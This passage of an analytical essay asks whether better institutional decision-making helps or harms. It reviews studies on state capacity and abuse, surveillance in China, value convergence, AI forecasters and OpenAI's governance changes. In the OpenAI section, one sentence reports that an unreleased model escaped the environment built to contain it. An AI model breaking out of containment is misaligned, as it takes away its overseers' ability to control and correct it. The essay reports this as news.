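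In *State Capacity, State Failure and Human Rights*, Englehart (2009) compared countries around the world over time. He used low tax revenue, corruption and a lack of law and order as signs of a weak state, and found that each went with worse protection of people's physical security. He argues this is because weak governments can't stop private individuals, or their own police and soldiers, from abusing people. Killings outside the law depended heavily on state capacity, whereas political imprisonment depended more on how democratic the country was. In a later book, Englehart adds that even strong authoritarian states tend to have better human rights conditions than weak ones.

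Improving institutions in general can reduce harm that results from weak supervision. If a policeman robs and beats travellers because nobody in the capital can supervise him, a more capable government will tend to reduce the abuse, even if its ministers care mainly about their own authority.

But Englehart's conclusion that excessively strong states are the less common problem is about the number of cases. A few very powerful states could still account for a large share of the victims, as D does in the invented example with four institutions. Abuse could also cause apparent weakness, because citizens may stop paying taxes to a government that terrorises them.

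#### Authorised and unauthorised abuse

Chae (2021) replied directly in *Are stronger states more humane?*, which covers 142 countries from 1981 to 2002. Chae separates abuses that a government authorises from those that its agents commit without permission. A stronger government of any kind should be able to reduce unauthorised abuses, but it has no reason to reduce the ones it ordered. Dictatorships can authorise more kinds of abuse than democracies can, so added capacity should improve human rights less under dictatorships. Chae found roughly this pattern, with capacity improving human rights in democracies but not necessarily in autocracies.

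The distinction is close to the one between error and intent, except that the same act can be both. A policeman who beats someone without authorisation does so deliberately, but the minister sees the beating as a failure. Whether better management will prevent it depends on who is managing whom.

A newer study, Chae's (2025) *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, is less encouraging. It covers 60 governments fighting 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. For each year of each conflict, Chae recorded whether the government had deliberately killed at least 25 civilians, which it had in about 35 per cent of cases. Chae measured military capacity by combining the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier.

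Military capacity seemed to make no difference across all the governments taken together, but its effect differed by type of government when Chae allowed it to vary. Raising capacity by one standard deviation above the average increased the probability of such killings by about 28 percentage points in a full dictatorship and by about 10 points in a government halfway between dictatorship and democracy. In a full democracy, it lowered the probability by about 9 points.

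Chae scores democracy from 0 to 1, and the estimates imply that added capacity reduces the killings only above a score of about 0.74. The average in the data was 0.59. If the estimates are right, then for a typical government in these civil wars, a stronger army went with more killing of civilians.

This looks like a measured benevolence threshold, but it applies to one kind of help in one situation. Every country in the data was already fighting rebels. A strong army may discourage people from starting a rebellion, and the data would not include those peaceful years. Soldiers and weapons are also much closer to power than to good judgement, and Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain had already called power the riskiest thing to increase.

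Democracy does not protect everyone equally. Chae found that military capacity was associated with more violence against ethnic groups shut out of political power, whatever the type of government. Sri Lanka, which held competitive elections, spent roughly 75 times as much per soldier in 2009 as Somalia's transitional government did. Observers reported that Sri Lankan forces repeatedly shelled areas full of Tamil civilians that year. In Somalia, observers blamed atrocities on the government's weakness. Chae's explanation is that leaders lose little politically by killing people with no votes and few allies, so a stronger army makes the killing easier without giving them a reason to stop.

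#### Cameras and protests in China

Research on facial recognition may come closest to decision quality, because the technology makes a government better at predicting and identifying. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts. They picked out the contracts under which local police and other security agencies bought systems from facial-recognition companies.

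They found that these agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. This could be a coincidence if, say, fast-growing cities had both more protests and bigger budgets. Beraja and colleagues therefore also used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy, and got similar results.

Comparing places with and without facial recognition systems wouldn't show whether the systems worked, because the police buy them where they expect trouble. The researchers instead looked at what happened when the weather favoured protest. Such weather led to less unrest in areas that had already built up more facial recognition for the police than it did elsewhere. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it more likely that police use was the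 cause.

The purchases also strengthened the companies. Two years after a first contract with a security agency in an area of high unrest, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary customers, and companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that improves its control this way may therefore be able to buy better tools later.

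For supporters of selective improvement, this is a fairly clear example of a better tool helping a government do something many of its citizens would object to. It is harder to say how much harm it did, because Beraja and colleagues counted protests, demands and threats, not arrests or injuries. Some of the protests that didn't happen might have turned violent, and others might have got unpaid workers their wages. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

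Englehart and Beraja et al. could both be right, because they measured different things. A government with better control of its territory may have both fewer killings by police and fewer protests. Englehart's finding that political imprisonment depended less on capacity and more on democracy than the other abuses did hints at this. A state that frightens people enough also has less need to kill them, so a low number of killings can indicate either good policing or very effective repression.

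The dispute is about what happens when a government's judgement improves while its power stays fixed, and none of these studies tested that. Tax revenue, soldiers and cameras all let a government do more, however carefully it makes decisions. A more direct test would be to train officials in randomly chosen ministries to make forecasts and review their decisions, then track what happens to the people those ministries govern. Even that would mostly measure harm by error, because a ministry that meant to do harm would have little reason to take part.

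## Does better reasoning change goals, and who adopts new tools?

A ministry that means to do harm may turn down a forecasting course but can still learn to reason better in other ways. Value-neutral improvement would be much easier to defend if better reasoning also improved institutions' goals, or if well-meaning institutions adopted new tools well before harmful ones did. In the invented example with four institutions, either a modest shift in D's goals or slower adoption by D turned a net harm into a net gain.

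### Intelligence without better goals

Vaintrob saw no clear argument that a general improvement in an institution's decision-making would also improve its values. This doubt draws on the orthogonality thesis, an idea from writing on AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A chess program that looks twice as many moves ahead will play better, but its goal will still be to win. Likewise, a ministry might become much better at planning without changing its goals.

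The thesis refutes the claim that better reasoning must improve an institution's goals, but it leaves open whether better reasoning often does so. Intelligence and kindness could be independent in principle and still tend to go together in ministries, whose staff mostly grew up with similar ideas about lying and cruelty.

One of Vaintrob's readers suggested how better reasoning might change an institution's goals. A more coherent institution may follow its official mandate more closely, and a more transparent one gives its staff fewer chances to take bribes. Both changes would help at a customs office that is supposed to treat every importer alike, but they would do harm at a secret police force, where the mandate itself is harmful and bribing a guard may be a prisoner's best hope.

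### Values that are really beliefs

Many of the things an institution seems to value are only means to something else. A town council may defend every parking space because it thinks the shops would close without them. If a survey finds that most customers come on foot, the council may start to want wider pavements, but its goal is still to keep the shops open.

In the discussion Drescher started about how better collective decisions might backfire, Ozzie Gooen suggested that many values are instrumental, so influential work on decision-making could change them. Gooen also expected values to converge somewhat as people became more intelligent, but didn't know how much. Drescher guessed that the effect would be neither tiny nor large enough to rely on.

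Better information can also remove values that happened to be good. Imagine a chemical company that spends £300,000 a year on extra safety checks because it believes that, without them, it would have a 5 per cent chance each year of a spill costing it £10 million. The expected saving is £500,000 a year, so the checks are worth the money. The company then analyses the risk more carefully, estimates the chance at 1 per cent, and drops the checks because the expected saving is only £100,000. If most of the damage from a spill would fall on people downstream, they were better off when the company was wrong. Similarly, a government may tolerate a minority only because it overestimates the risk of a revolt.

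The hope that better reasoning corrects values depends on the assumption that institutions' mistakes make them behave worse more often than better. This is plausible, since many harmful policies also fail by their own standards, but nobody has counted how often mistakes have each effect.

There is some evidence that practice in forecasting affects people's attitudes. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that people who take part in forecasting tournaments tend to become less polarised in their politics, presumably because it is hard to forecast well with a closed mind. Less polarised officials are probably easier to bargain with. But officials who come closer to agreeing on taxation, for example, may still care very little about foreigners.

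### Can an institution be good at doing harm?

Another reader doubted that decision quality and values could be independent, because bad values lead to bad decisions. Being organised, for example, is a good value that also improves decisions. The reader also thought the idea of value neutrality was dangerous, because people pay less attention to the effects of things they regard as neutral. People often regard the economy as neutral, although it largely excludes the interests of animals and future generations.

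Someone replied that a terrorist organisation can be extremely good at bringing about extremely bad results, whether or not objective moral truths exist. The first reader answered that "terrorist" is not a neutral word either, since people once applied it to Nelson Mandela. That is a fair point about the word, but the objection still fails, because a group that wants to poison a city's water can plan the attack carelessly or well, whatever people call the group.

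The reader was right that some habits are both virtues and aids to good decisions. Honesty between colleagues is one, because managers who hear only good news make poor plans. But officials who are always honest with each other may still lie to everyone else.

Moss gave a clearer example of overlap, in which one decision can improve both a charity's goals and its ability to pursue them. A charity that decides to work across a wider area has improved its values by the standards of effective altruism, and it may also attract new funders and become more capable. Reformers can look for more changes like this, but a better forecasting method will not necessarily have both effects.

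### Does reflection bring values together?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines a much more ambitious version of Gooen's hope. In this version, most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. Forethought concludes that this is unlikely, even with the help of superintelligent AI.

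The essay accepts that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. AI systems could settle many of these factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise as soon as they saw them.

But people may agree today for reasons that will not last. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, partly because they are useful for almost any other purpose. People also have strong reasons to conform. In 1890, under intense pressure from the American federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should stop practising polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. This suggests that pressure can change an institution's values quite thoroughly, but it is little evidence that better reasoning can.

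Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk from a shared starting point. If two people set off in directions ten degrees apart, they are less than two metres apart after walking 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. People who have done little moral reflection may therefore have similar values mainly because they haven't reflected enough to diverge.

Many people will also not want to reflect on their goals. Forethought notes that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. This seems the most serious difficulty for institutions, because a minister can use an AI adviser in the same way.

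Reformers also cannot count on success to make people generous. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, that wealth would earn $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income.

Forethought's main argument is meant to work whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may seem so strange that people would rather not learn them, or people might learn them and not act on them, like the many people who believe they should give more to charity but don't. If they don't exist, it is hard to see why people who start from different views and reflect in different ways would reach the same conclusions. Even two people who decide that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best.

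However, Forethought is looking for agreement precise enough to achieve most of the value the future could contain, which is a very high standard. A reformer might be content if a finance ministry stopped subsidising coal. According to the essay, people with quite different values could agree on early priorities such as curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. That may be most of the agreement a reformer needs for the next few decades.

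Forethought is more hopeful about partial agreement combined with trade. In its example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter, both will think the world has improved. Better reasoning could do good by helping people find more of these bargains, without changing anyone's goals. But someone who doesn't care about animals could also threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays. Forethought thinks that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value.

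### Who gets new tools first?

Even if better reasoning mostly leaves goals unchanged, value-neutral work could do more good than harm, provided that well-meaning institutions adopt the results sooner than others. Vaintrob found faster adoption by well-meaning institutions implausible, because some seriously harmful institutions are efficient and keen on new technology, while some benign ones are inefficient and slow to change. Vaintrob thought it safest to assume that an institution's values won't affect whether it adopts a tool, unless reformers deliberately encourage the better institutions to do so.

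Moss thought Vaintrob had dismissed the idea too quickly, because professions have so little contact with each other that a tool open to anyone may still spread mainly through its makers' networks. If the makers are well-intentioned, many of the first users will be too. Moss believed something like this was happening with Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts on questions of global importance. Vaintrob called this a really good point. Gooen had similarly noticed that effective altruists were quick to adopt probabilistic estimates and the methods of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, while most other groups were not.

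Drescher wondered whether effective altruists had adopted the tools because of incentives rather than good values. If the tools suited their aims, they might suit a group with much worse aims equally well. Expertise could give some protection, because people who can use these tools can usually find other work and may refuse to work for a harmful employer. But a charming narcissist can convince good people that they are joining a noble cause, so Drescher expected this protection to fail often.

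A head start also has to be fairly long to make much difference. Suppose a tool lets well-meaning institutions do 10 extra units of good a year, and harmful ones 15 extra units of harm. If the harmful ones adopt it four years later, the net effect over a decade is (10 × 10) − (6 × 15) = +10. If they adopt it only two years later, it is (10 × 10) − (8 × 15) = −20.

#### Spies and traders

The history of forecasting doesn't fit Moss's account very well. The American intelligence services were already paying for forecasting research, though not necessarily using it, in 2011, when IARPA ran its tournament and effective altruism barely existed. An intelligence service may do a lot of good, but it works for the advantage of one government, which is not what Moss meant by well-intentioned adoption.

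Moss also pointed out that Denmark's government may make better decisions than the United States government, but its decisions don't matter more. Similarly, a hundred small charities that adopt Metaculus may have less effect than one large agency that adopts a similar tool.

Trading firms have an even more direct reason to want good forecasts. Kalshi, a prediction market, sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 50 cents and a trader knows the real chance is 55 per cent, the trader can expect to make 5 cents by buying it, a 10 per cent return. A charity that learns the same thing has to change its plans before it gains anything.

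Some forecasters have already used AI this way. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another whose company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Mantic, a London company, aims to sell businesses and governments forecasts of supply-chain disruptions and geopolitical shocks, according to UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025). Its investors include DRW Venture, the investment arm of a trading firm, according to Tech.eu's *London-based startup that claims to have built an AI system to predict* (2026).

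Large investors have also adopted related tools. The hedge fund Man Group uses AI agents to reduce information about companies to a few important questions. FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, reports that this cuts analysis time by 80 per cent. Metaculus (2026) now offers private versions of its platform and the services of professional forecasters, which suggests that its customers need not come through the networks Moss had in mind.

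Nobody seems to have published a count of the institutions that use AI forecasts, and one would be hard to make because the heaviest users may have good reasons to keep quiet. A trader who reveals a profitable forecast will soon lose the profit, and an intelligence service rarely discusses its methods. The visible users are therefore likely to look more public-spirited than the rest. This may also have influenced Moss's impression, since Metaculus began as a public website and people who wanted secret forecasts would have gone elsewhere.

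### AI forecasters catch up

When Vaintrob and Moss discussed adoption in 2021, an institution that wanted excellent forecasts had to find excellent forecasters. AI systems have now reached roughly the same standard. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, which are AI systems that make forecasts by themselves. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

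| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far below a team of the best ten.

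AI systems have also done well in open competition. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and machines. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second in the cup in September.

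ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows similar results. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI system 68.8, compared with 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty.

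Price may matter more for adoption than small gains in accuracy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports asking an AI system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7 per cent chance. A second AI system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Alexander says a human team would previously have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. He also estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

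### What remains of selective release?

Cheap forecasts make it much harder to give a tool only to well-meaning institutions. In the discussion that Drescher started, NunoSempere suggested that developers could keep decision-making tools within effective altruism by using a lot of jargon, leaving important know-how unwritten, or passing the tools only from master to student. Drescher enjoyed the last idea but thought secrecy would remove many of the benefits of a collaborative system. Drescher preferred to monitor who was using the software and respond to problems, but admitted that this safeguard was weak and would be adequate only if a harmful user was very unlikely to gain power too fast for anyone to react.

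NunoSempere gave FTX as an example of a company that was not value-neutral. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders presumably meant to donate their money to effective causes. It collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted its co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud.

If general models are six months behind, a company that sells its specialised forecasts only to charities gives them a lead of about six months. For the example tool that does 10 units of good and 15 of harm a year, that lead changes the total over a decade from −50 to −42.5. Withholding the tool from harmful institutions makes little difference because they soon get an equivalent elsewhere.

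Helping well-meaning institutions adopt the tool sooner is more promising. In the same example, each year earlier that they start using it adds 10 units of good, whatever the harmful institutions do. If Vaintrob was right that benign institutions are often slow to change, some may need this help even when forecasts cost very little.

They may also need help deciding what to ask. A minister considering closing schools in an epidemic wants to know how many people will fall ill if the schools close and how many if they stay open. Alexander lists these conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI, although decisions most often need this kind. The minister also has to be willing to act on an unwelcome answer, and a forecasting system can't ensure that.

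Automated forecasts may even weaken the hope that better reasoning improves attitudes. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting lies in the process, because it makes experts and decision-makers think carefully together about what might happen. The fall in polarisation came from taking part in tournaments, and officials who only read a machine-generated percentage do not go through that process. Exercises in which officials make the forecasts themselves still take time and skilled people, so an adviser who can run only a few each year must choose which institutions to invite.

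## Can outsiders tell which institutions to help?

An adviser who can help only a few institutions has to judge which ones have good goals. Those goals then need to last as long as the help does, and the help has to stay with the institution that received it.

### What an institution says and what it does

Ian David Moss described a private health insurer with an admirable mission but predatory practices. Vaintrob counted it as badly aligned, because alignment depends on the goals an institution acts on, but suggested separate terms for alignment in stated goals and alignment in practice.

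An adviser can read an institution's mission statement but has to infer the goals behind its conduct. An insurer that refuses to pay for an expensive drug may be protecting its profits, or it may be sparing other patients the cost of a drug that doesn't work. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims in a year, ten patients appeal and eight of them win. That doesn't mean 80 per cent of all the refusals were wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, though some of them may have been too ill to try. The rules for managers' bonuses would probably reveal more about the insurer's goals, but outsiders seldom see them.

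People inside an institution may also want different things. The insurer's doctors may care about patients even if its finance director doesn't. Moss pointed out that reformers can work with one team, or on one decision, inside an institution whose overall goals are poor. For example, an adviser could help the staff who review wrongful refusals. The adviser would then need to know only what that team does and whether the company listens to it.

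Checking institutions before helping them can be worthwhile even if the check is fairly inaccurate. Suppose 100 institutions ask for a course that raises decision quality by 0.1. Seventy have a power of 1 and an alignment of 0.3, and the other thirty have a power of 3 and an alignment of −0.5. Teaching all of them does 2.1 units of good and 4.5 of harm, a net harm of 2.4. A check that classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly would admit 56 good institutions and 6 harmful ones, for a net gain of 0.78. But if the harmful institutions learn what the adviser looks for, and 20 of them pass, the result is a net harm of 1.32.

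If the help is valuable, harmful institutions have a good reason to learn how to appear worth helping. An adviser should therefore give most weight to evidence that is expensive to fake, such as a decision that cost the institution a lot of money but served its mission.

### Whose standard of good?

A few advisers may decide that a government is too selfish to deserve help even though millions of people voted for it. Suppose voters elect a party that promises to cut foreign aid and spend the money on hospitals at home. An adviser who refuses to train its treasury officials is putting their own view of what foreigners deserve above the electorate's. Several respondents to the 2021 survey on the field's definition had a similar worry about imposing an ideology.

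One reply is that organisations are not citizens. Moss observed that people in effective altruism are much more willing to rank the values of organisations than those of voters, because organisations lack the rights people have and can accumulate power much more easily. Refusing to help also leaves the voters' decision in place, since the treasury can hire somebody else to train its staff, while the people who lose the aid had no vote in the election.

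This reply is convincing when a volunteer declines to run a workshop. It is weaker when the institution cannot get the help elsewhere. For example, a great power that withholds weapons from a government fighting a rebellion may decide who wins.

Advisers can avoid some of the disagreement by setting a minimum standard instead of ranking institutions from best to worst. People who disagree about how much a ministry should care about animals or what happens in 2200 can usually agree that the police should not torture prisoners. A minimum standard will admit many institutions with mediocre goals, but advisers need much less confidence in their own moral views to apply it.

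### The most influential institutions

In 2022, the Effective Institutions Project looked for the institutions whose improvement would matter most. It assembled 1,207 candidates from existing lists of large employers, foundations, universities and companies, and added government bodies. It then identified which institutions supplied the most members to 55 global commissions, and asked 92 experts to name the most powerful institutions, and 30 replied. This produced a short list of 77.

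Volunteers wrote profiles of 41 of these institutions. Each profile covered the institution's structure, its effect on people's lives in normal and extreme times, its likely future and its capacity for change. The project then imagined spending $100 million on a well-designed plan for each institution. It used a model with more than 1,700 variables, based on its 2021 framework, to estimate how much this would increase human wellbeing over ten years and reduce existential risk over a hundred.

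Seven institutions ranked in the top ten for both wellbeing and existential risk: Amazon, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, the AI company DeepMind, Meta (which owns Facebook), OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President and the US National Security Council. Google, China's State Council and the World Health Organization were in the top ten only for wellbeing, and Alphabet, the European Union and the US Congress only for existential risk.

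The project scored each institution on how much it affects the world and how open it is to change, but described no test of whether the institution's goals were good. The project told readers not to treat the list as a recommendation to start work at once.

A ranking like this can badly mislead a selective reformer, because uncertainty about goals matters more in a powerful institution. For example, an adviser might think that an institution with a power of 10 has a 60 per cent chance of an alignment of 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance of an alignment of −0.4. Its expected alignment is 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02, so each unit of decision quality is worth only 0.2. A small charity with a power of 1 and a known alignment of 0.6 would be a better choice. But if the adviser could find out the institution's real goals first, and help only if they were good, the expected value would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8.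 A more powerful institution therefore justifies more investigation before the adviser offers any help.

An adviser can also choose which subjects to help with. For the Politburo, the Effective Institutions Project suggested climate change, biological risks and AI safety, where the Chinese government can see that its own citizens' welfare is at stake. It expected people and organisations inside China to be better placed than foreigners to do this work. A government might still use what it learned about planning for floods to plan something harmful, so limiting help to certain subjects works best when the knowledge is specific to them.

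Some readers doubted that the ranking gave enough weight to how hard these institutions are to change. Of the 13 institutions on either list, eight were also among those the experts had named most often as powerful, so considering openness to change had not changed the results much. Moss answered that the model already included the assumption that large and bureaucratic institutions would be harder to influence, and mentioned sharing seven LinkedIn connections with the president's chief of staff. Those connections might get an adviser a meeting, but changing how the White House makes decisions is much harder.

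One of these readers also noticed that the White House's structure and priorities are easy to change, which counts both for and against working there, because the next administration can change them again.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI had about 250 employees when the ranking came out. The Effective Institutions Project thought OpenAI's small size and altruistic origins made it more open to correction than older institutions, but also reported concerns that OpenAI was focusing too much on making AI more capable and too little on safety.

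OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In its profile on key institutions, 80,000 Hours praised OpenAI for putting the subsidiary under the nonprofit's board so that profit would not override the mission. 80,000 Hours thought this was better than a traditional commercial structure but was unsure it was enough, and took seriously the concern that OpenAI's actions might encourage a race.

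In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal were leaving the board. The nonprofit had full legal control of the company, but it could not use that control against the wishes of the staff.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit would focus on charitable work in areas such as health and education. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general decided not to object to a revised plan after a review lasting more than a year. California's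 attorney general reached a similar agreement, and OpenAI completed the change in October 2025.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had criticised the original plan, compares the old structure, the proposal and the outcome:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
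| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | None | Safety decisions and the choice of directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer rival that is close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | About 9 to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

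*Not For Private Gain* called this much better than the proposal but a significant step down from the old structure. Shareholders can now dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year. The promise to help a safer rival is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company. The nonprofit's right to extra shares depends on the share price rising at least tenfold over 15 years, which might tempt it to favour speed over caution.

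On the other hand, state officials may supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because it has made them specific promises and has to meet with them regularly. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* agrees that the nonprofit's new control is weaker, but cites several major scandals under the old structure as evidence that corporate governance has limits. When the board tried to use the most important of its old powers, it failed. It is therefore hard to say whether the nonprofit has less real influence over the company now than it had in 2023.

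#### Where OpenAI stands now

OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the company's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and appoints all of its directors. The two boards share most of their members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical review of the first year, counts only two of the foundation's 11 directors who are not also on the company's board. It also reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders personally held shares.

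One of those two directors is Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment to the board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He said the world should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

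OpenAI's recent behaviour is hard to interpret. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. This is some evidence that the mission still influences expensive decisions, though a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If outsiders cannot establish whether a team exists, they will struggle to judge how much influence it has.

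OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public is just as ambiguous. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June, but that in September Altman ruled out a sale in 2026, calling the moment ill-advised given the work needed on safety. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that OpenAI has since lowered its fundraising targets because investors showed less interest than it expected. The delay could reflect caution, a weak market or both.

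The OpenAI Foundation has more money for good works than ever before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or around 0.025 per cent of its holdings at the end of that year. That year is not a fair test because the restructuring happened so late in it. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but it gave no timetable for spending the money when it announced this.

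Some people think a company's legal structure makes little difference. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary company, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust to protect its mission. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they put financial interest first when the two conflict, largely because advanced AI needs so much capital. Three companies under the same pressure cannot show how these structures would work elsewhere. But an adviser who took OpenAI's structure as proof of good goals was probably relying on weak evidence even before the structure changed.

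#### Help that outlasts the goals

Those who help an institution usually can't take the help back. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that a judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The case therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

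Suppose a new planning system lasts ten years and does 10 units of good a year while an institution's goals are good, but 10 units of harm a year once they turn bad. If the goals turn bad after seven years, the total is 70 − 30 = +40. If they turn bad after three, the total is 30 − 70 = −40. In the second case, an adviser who provided the same help as a yearly service could stop after the third year, leaving a total of +30. Services are therefore safer than permanent tools when goals may change, as long as the adviser notices the change and is willing to lose the client.

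### Military aid that reaches the wrong people

The United States has tried selective help on a large scale, with a minimum standard written into law. The Leahy laws, which date from 1997, forbid the State Department and the Defense Department to assist any unit of a foreign army or police force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. Officials look mainly for torture, unlawful killings, forced disappearances and rape.

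Before soldiers from a foreign battalion attend an American course, embassy staff check the soldiers, their unit and its commander against government files, news stories and reports from human rights groups. Officials in Washington then check further. If they find credible information about a gross violation of human rights, the unit cannot receive the aid unless its government takes steps to bring those responsible to justice. The laws allow some exceptions, including one for disaster relief.

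This design avoids some of the difficulties of judging a whole institution. Officials can refuse aid to one brigade without cutting off the entire army, and they judge the brigade by its soldiers' conduct rather than its commanders' stated values. A government that wants the aid restored also has a reason to punish the offenders, so the laws may change goals as well as select recipients.

But checking the recipient doesn't prevent the benefits from reaching somebody else. Suppose an army spends 60 on brigade A and 40 on brigade B, which has a record of murder. The United States gives 20 to A and nothing to B. If the army then moves 15 of its own money from A to B, A ends up with 65 and B with 55, so B has gained three-quarters of the value of the aid. Trained soldiers can also take their skills to another brigade.

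#### Bases and paramilitaries in Colombia

*Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* (Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu, 2015) studies a case in which aid seems to have leaked out of the army altogether. The Colombian government fought left-wing guerrillas for decades. Right-wing paramilitary groups also fought the guerrillas and often colluded with army units, although the paramilitaries were illegal and the United States did not officially support them.

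Dube and Naidu used data from 1988 to 2005 to compare municipalities that had a Colombian military base with those that did not. Comparing years of high and low aid would not have shown the aid's effect, because the US government might send more when violence is already rising. As an invented example, if paramilitary attacks rise from 10 to 16 near bases when aid increases, and from 10 to 12 elsewhere, the extra rise near bases is 4. Anything that affects the whole country equally, such as a failed peace negotiation, does not change this difference.

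The US government might still have increased aid because it expected trouble near the bases in particular. Dube and Naidu addressed this by using changes in US military aid to countries outside Latin America. That aid rises and falls with events such as the September 2001 attacks, which had nothing to do with conditions in individual Colombian towns.

They found that when American military aid rose by 1 per cent, paramilitary attacks rose by about 1.5 per cent more in municipalities with bases than in those without. The aid had no clear effect on guerrilla attacks, which it was supposed to reduce. Paramilitaries also killed more people near bases in election years, and voter turnout there fell, especially where the political contest was close. The most likely explanation is that some of the army's new resources, such as weapons or intelligence, reached the paramilitaries.

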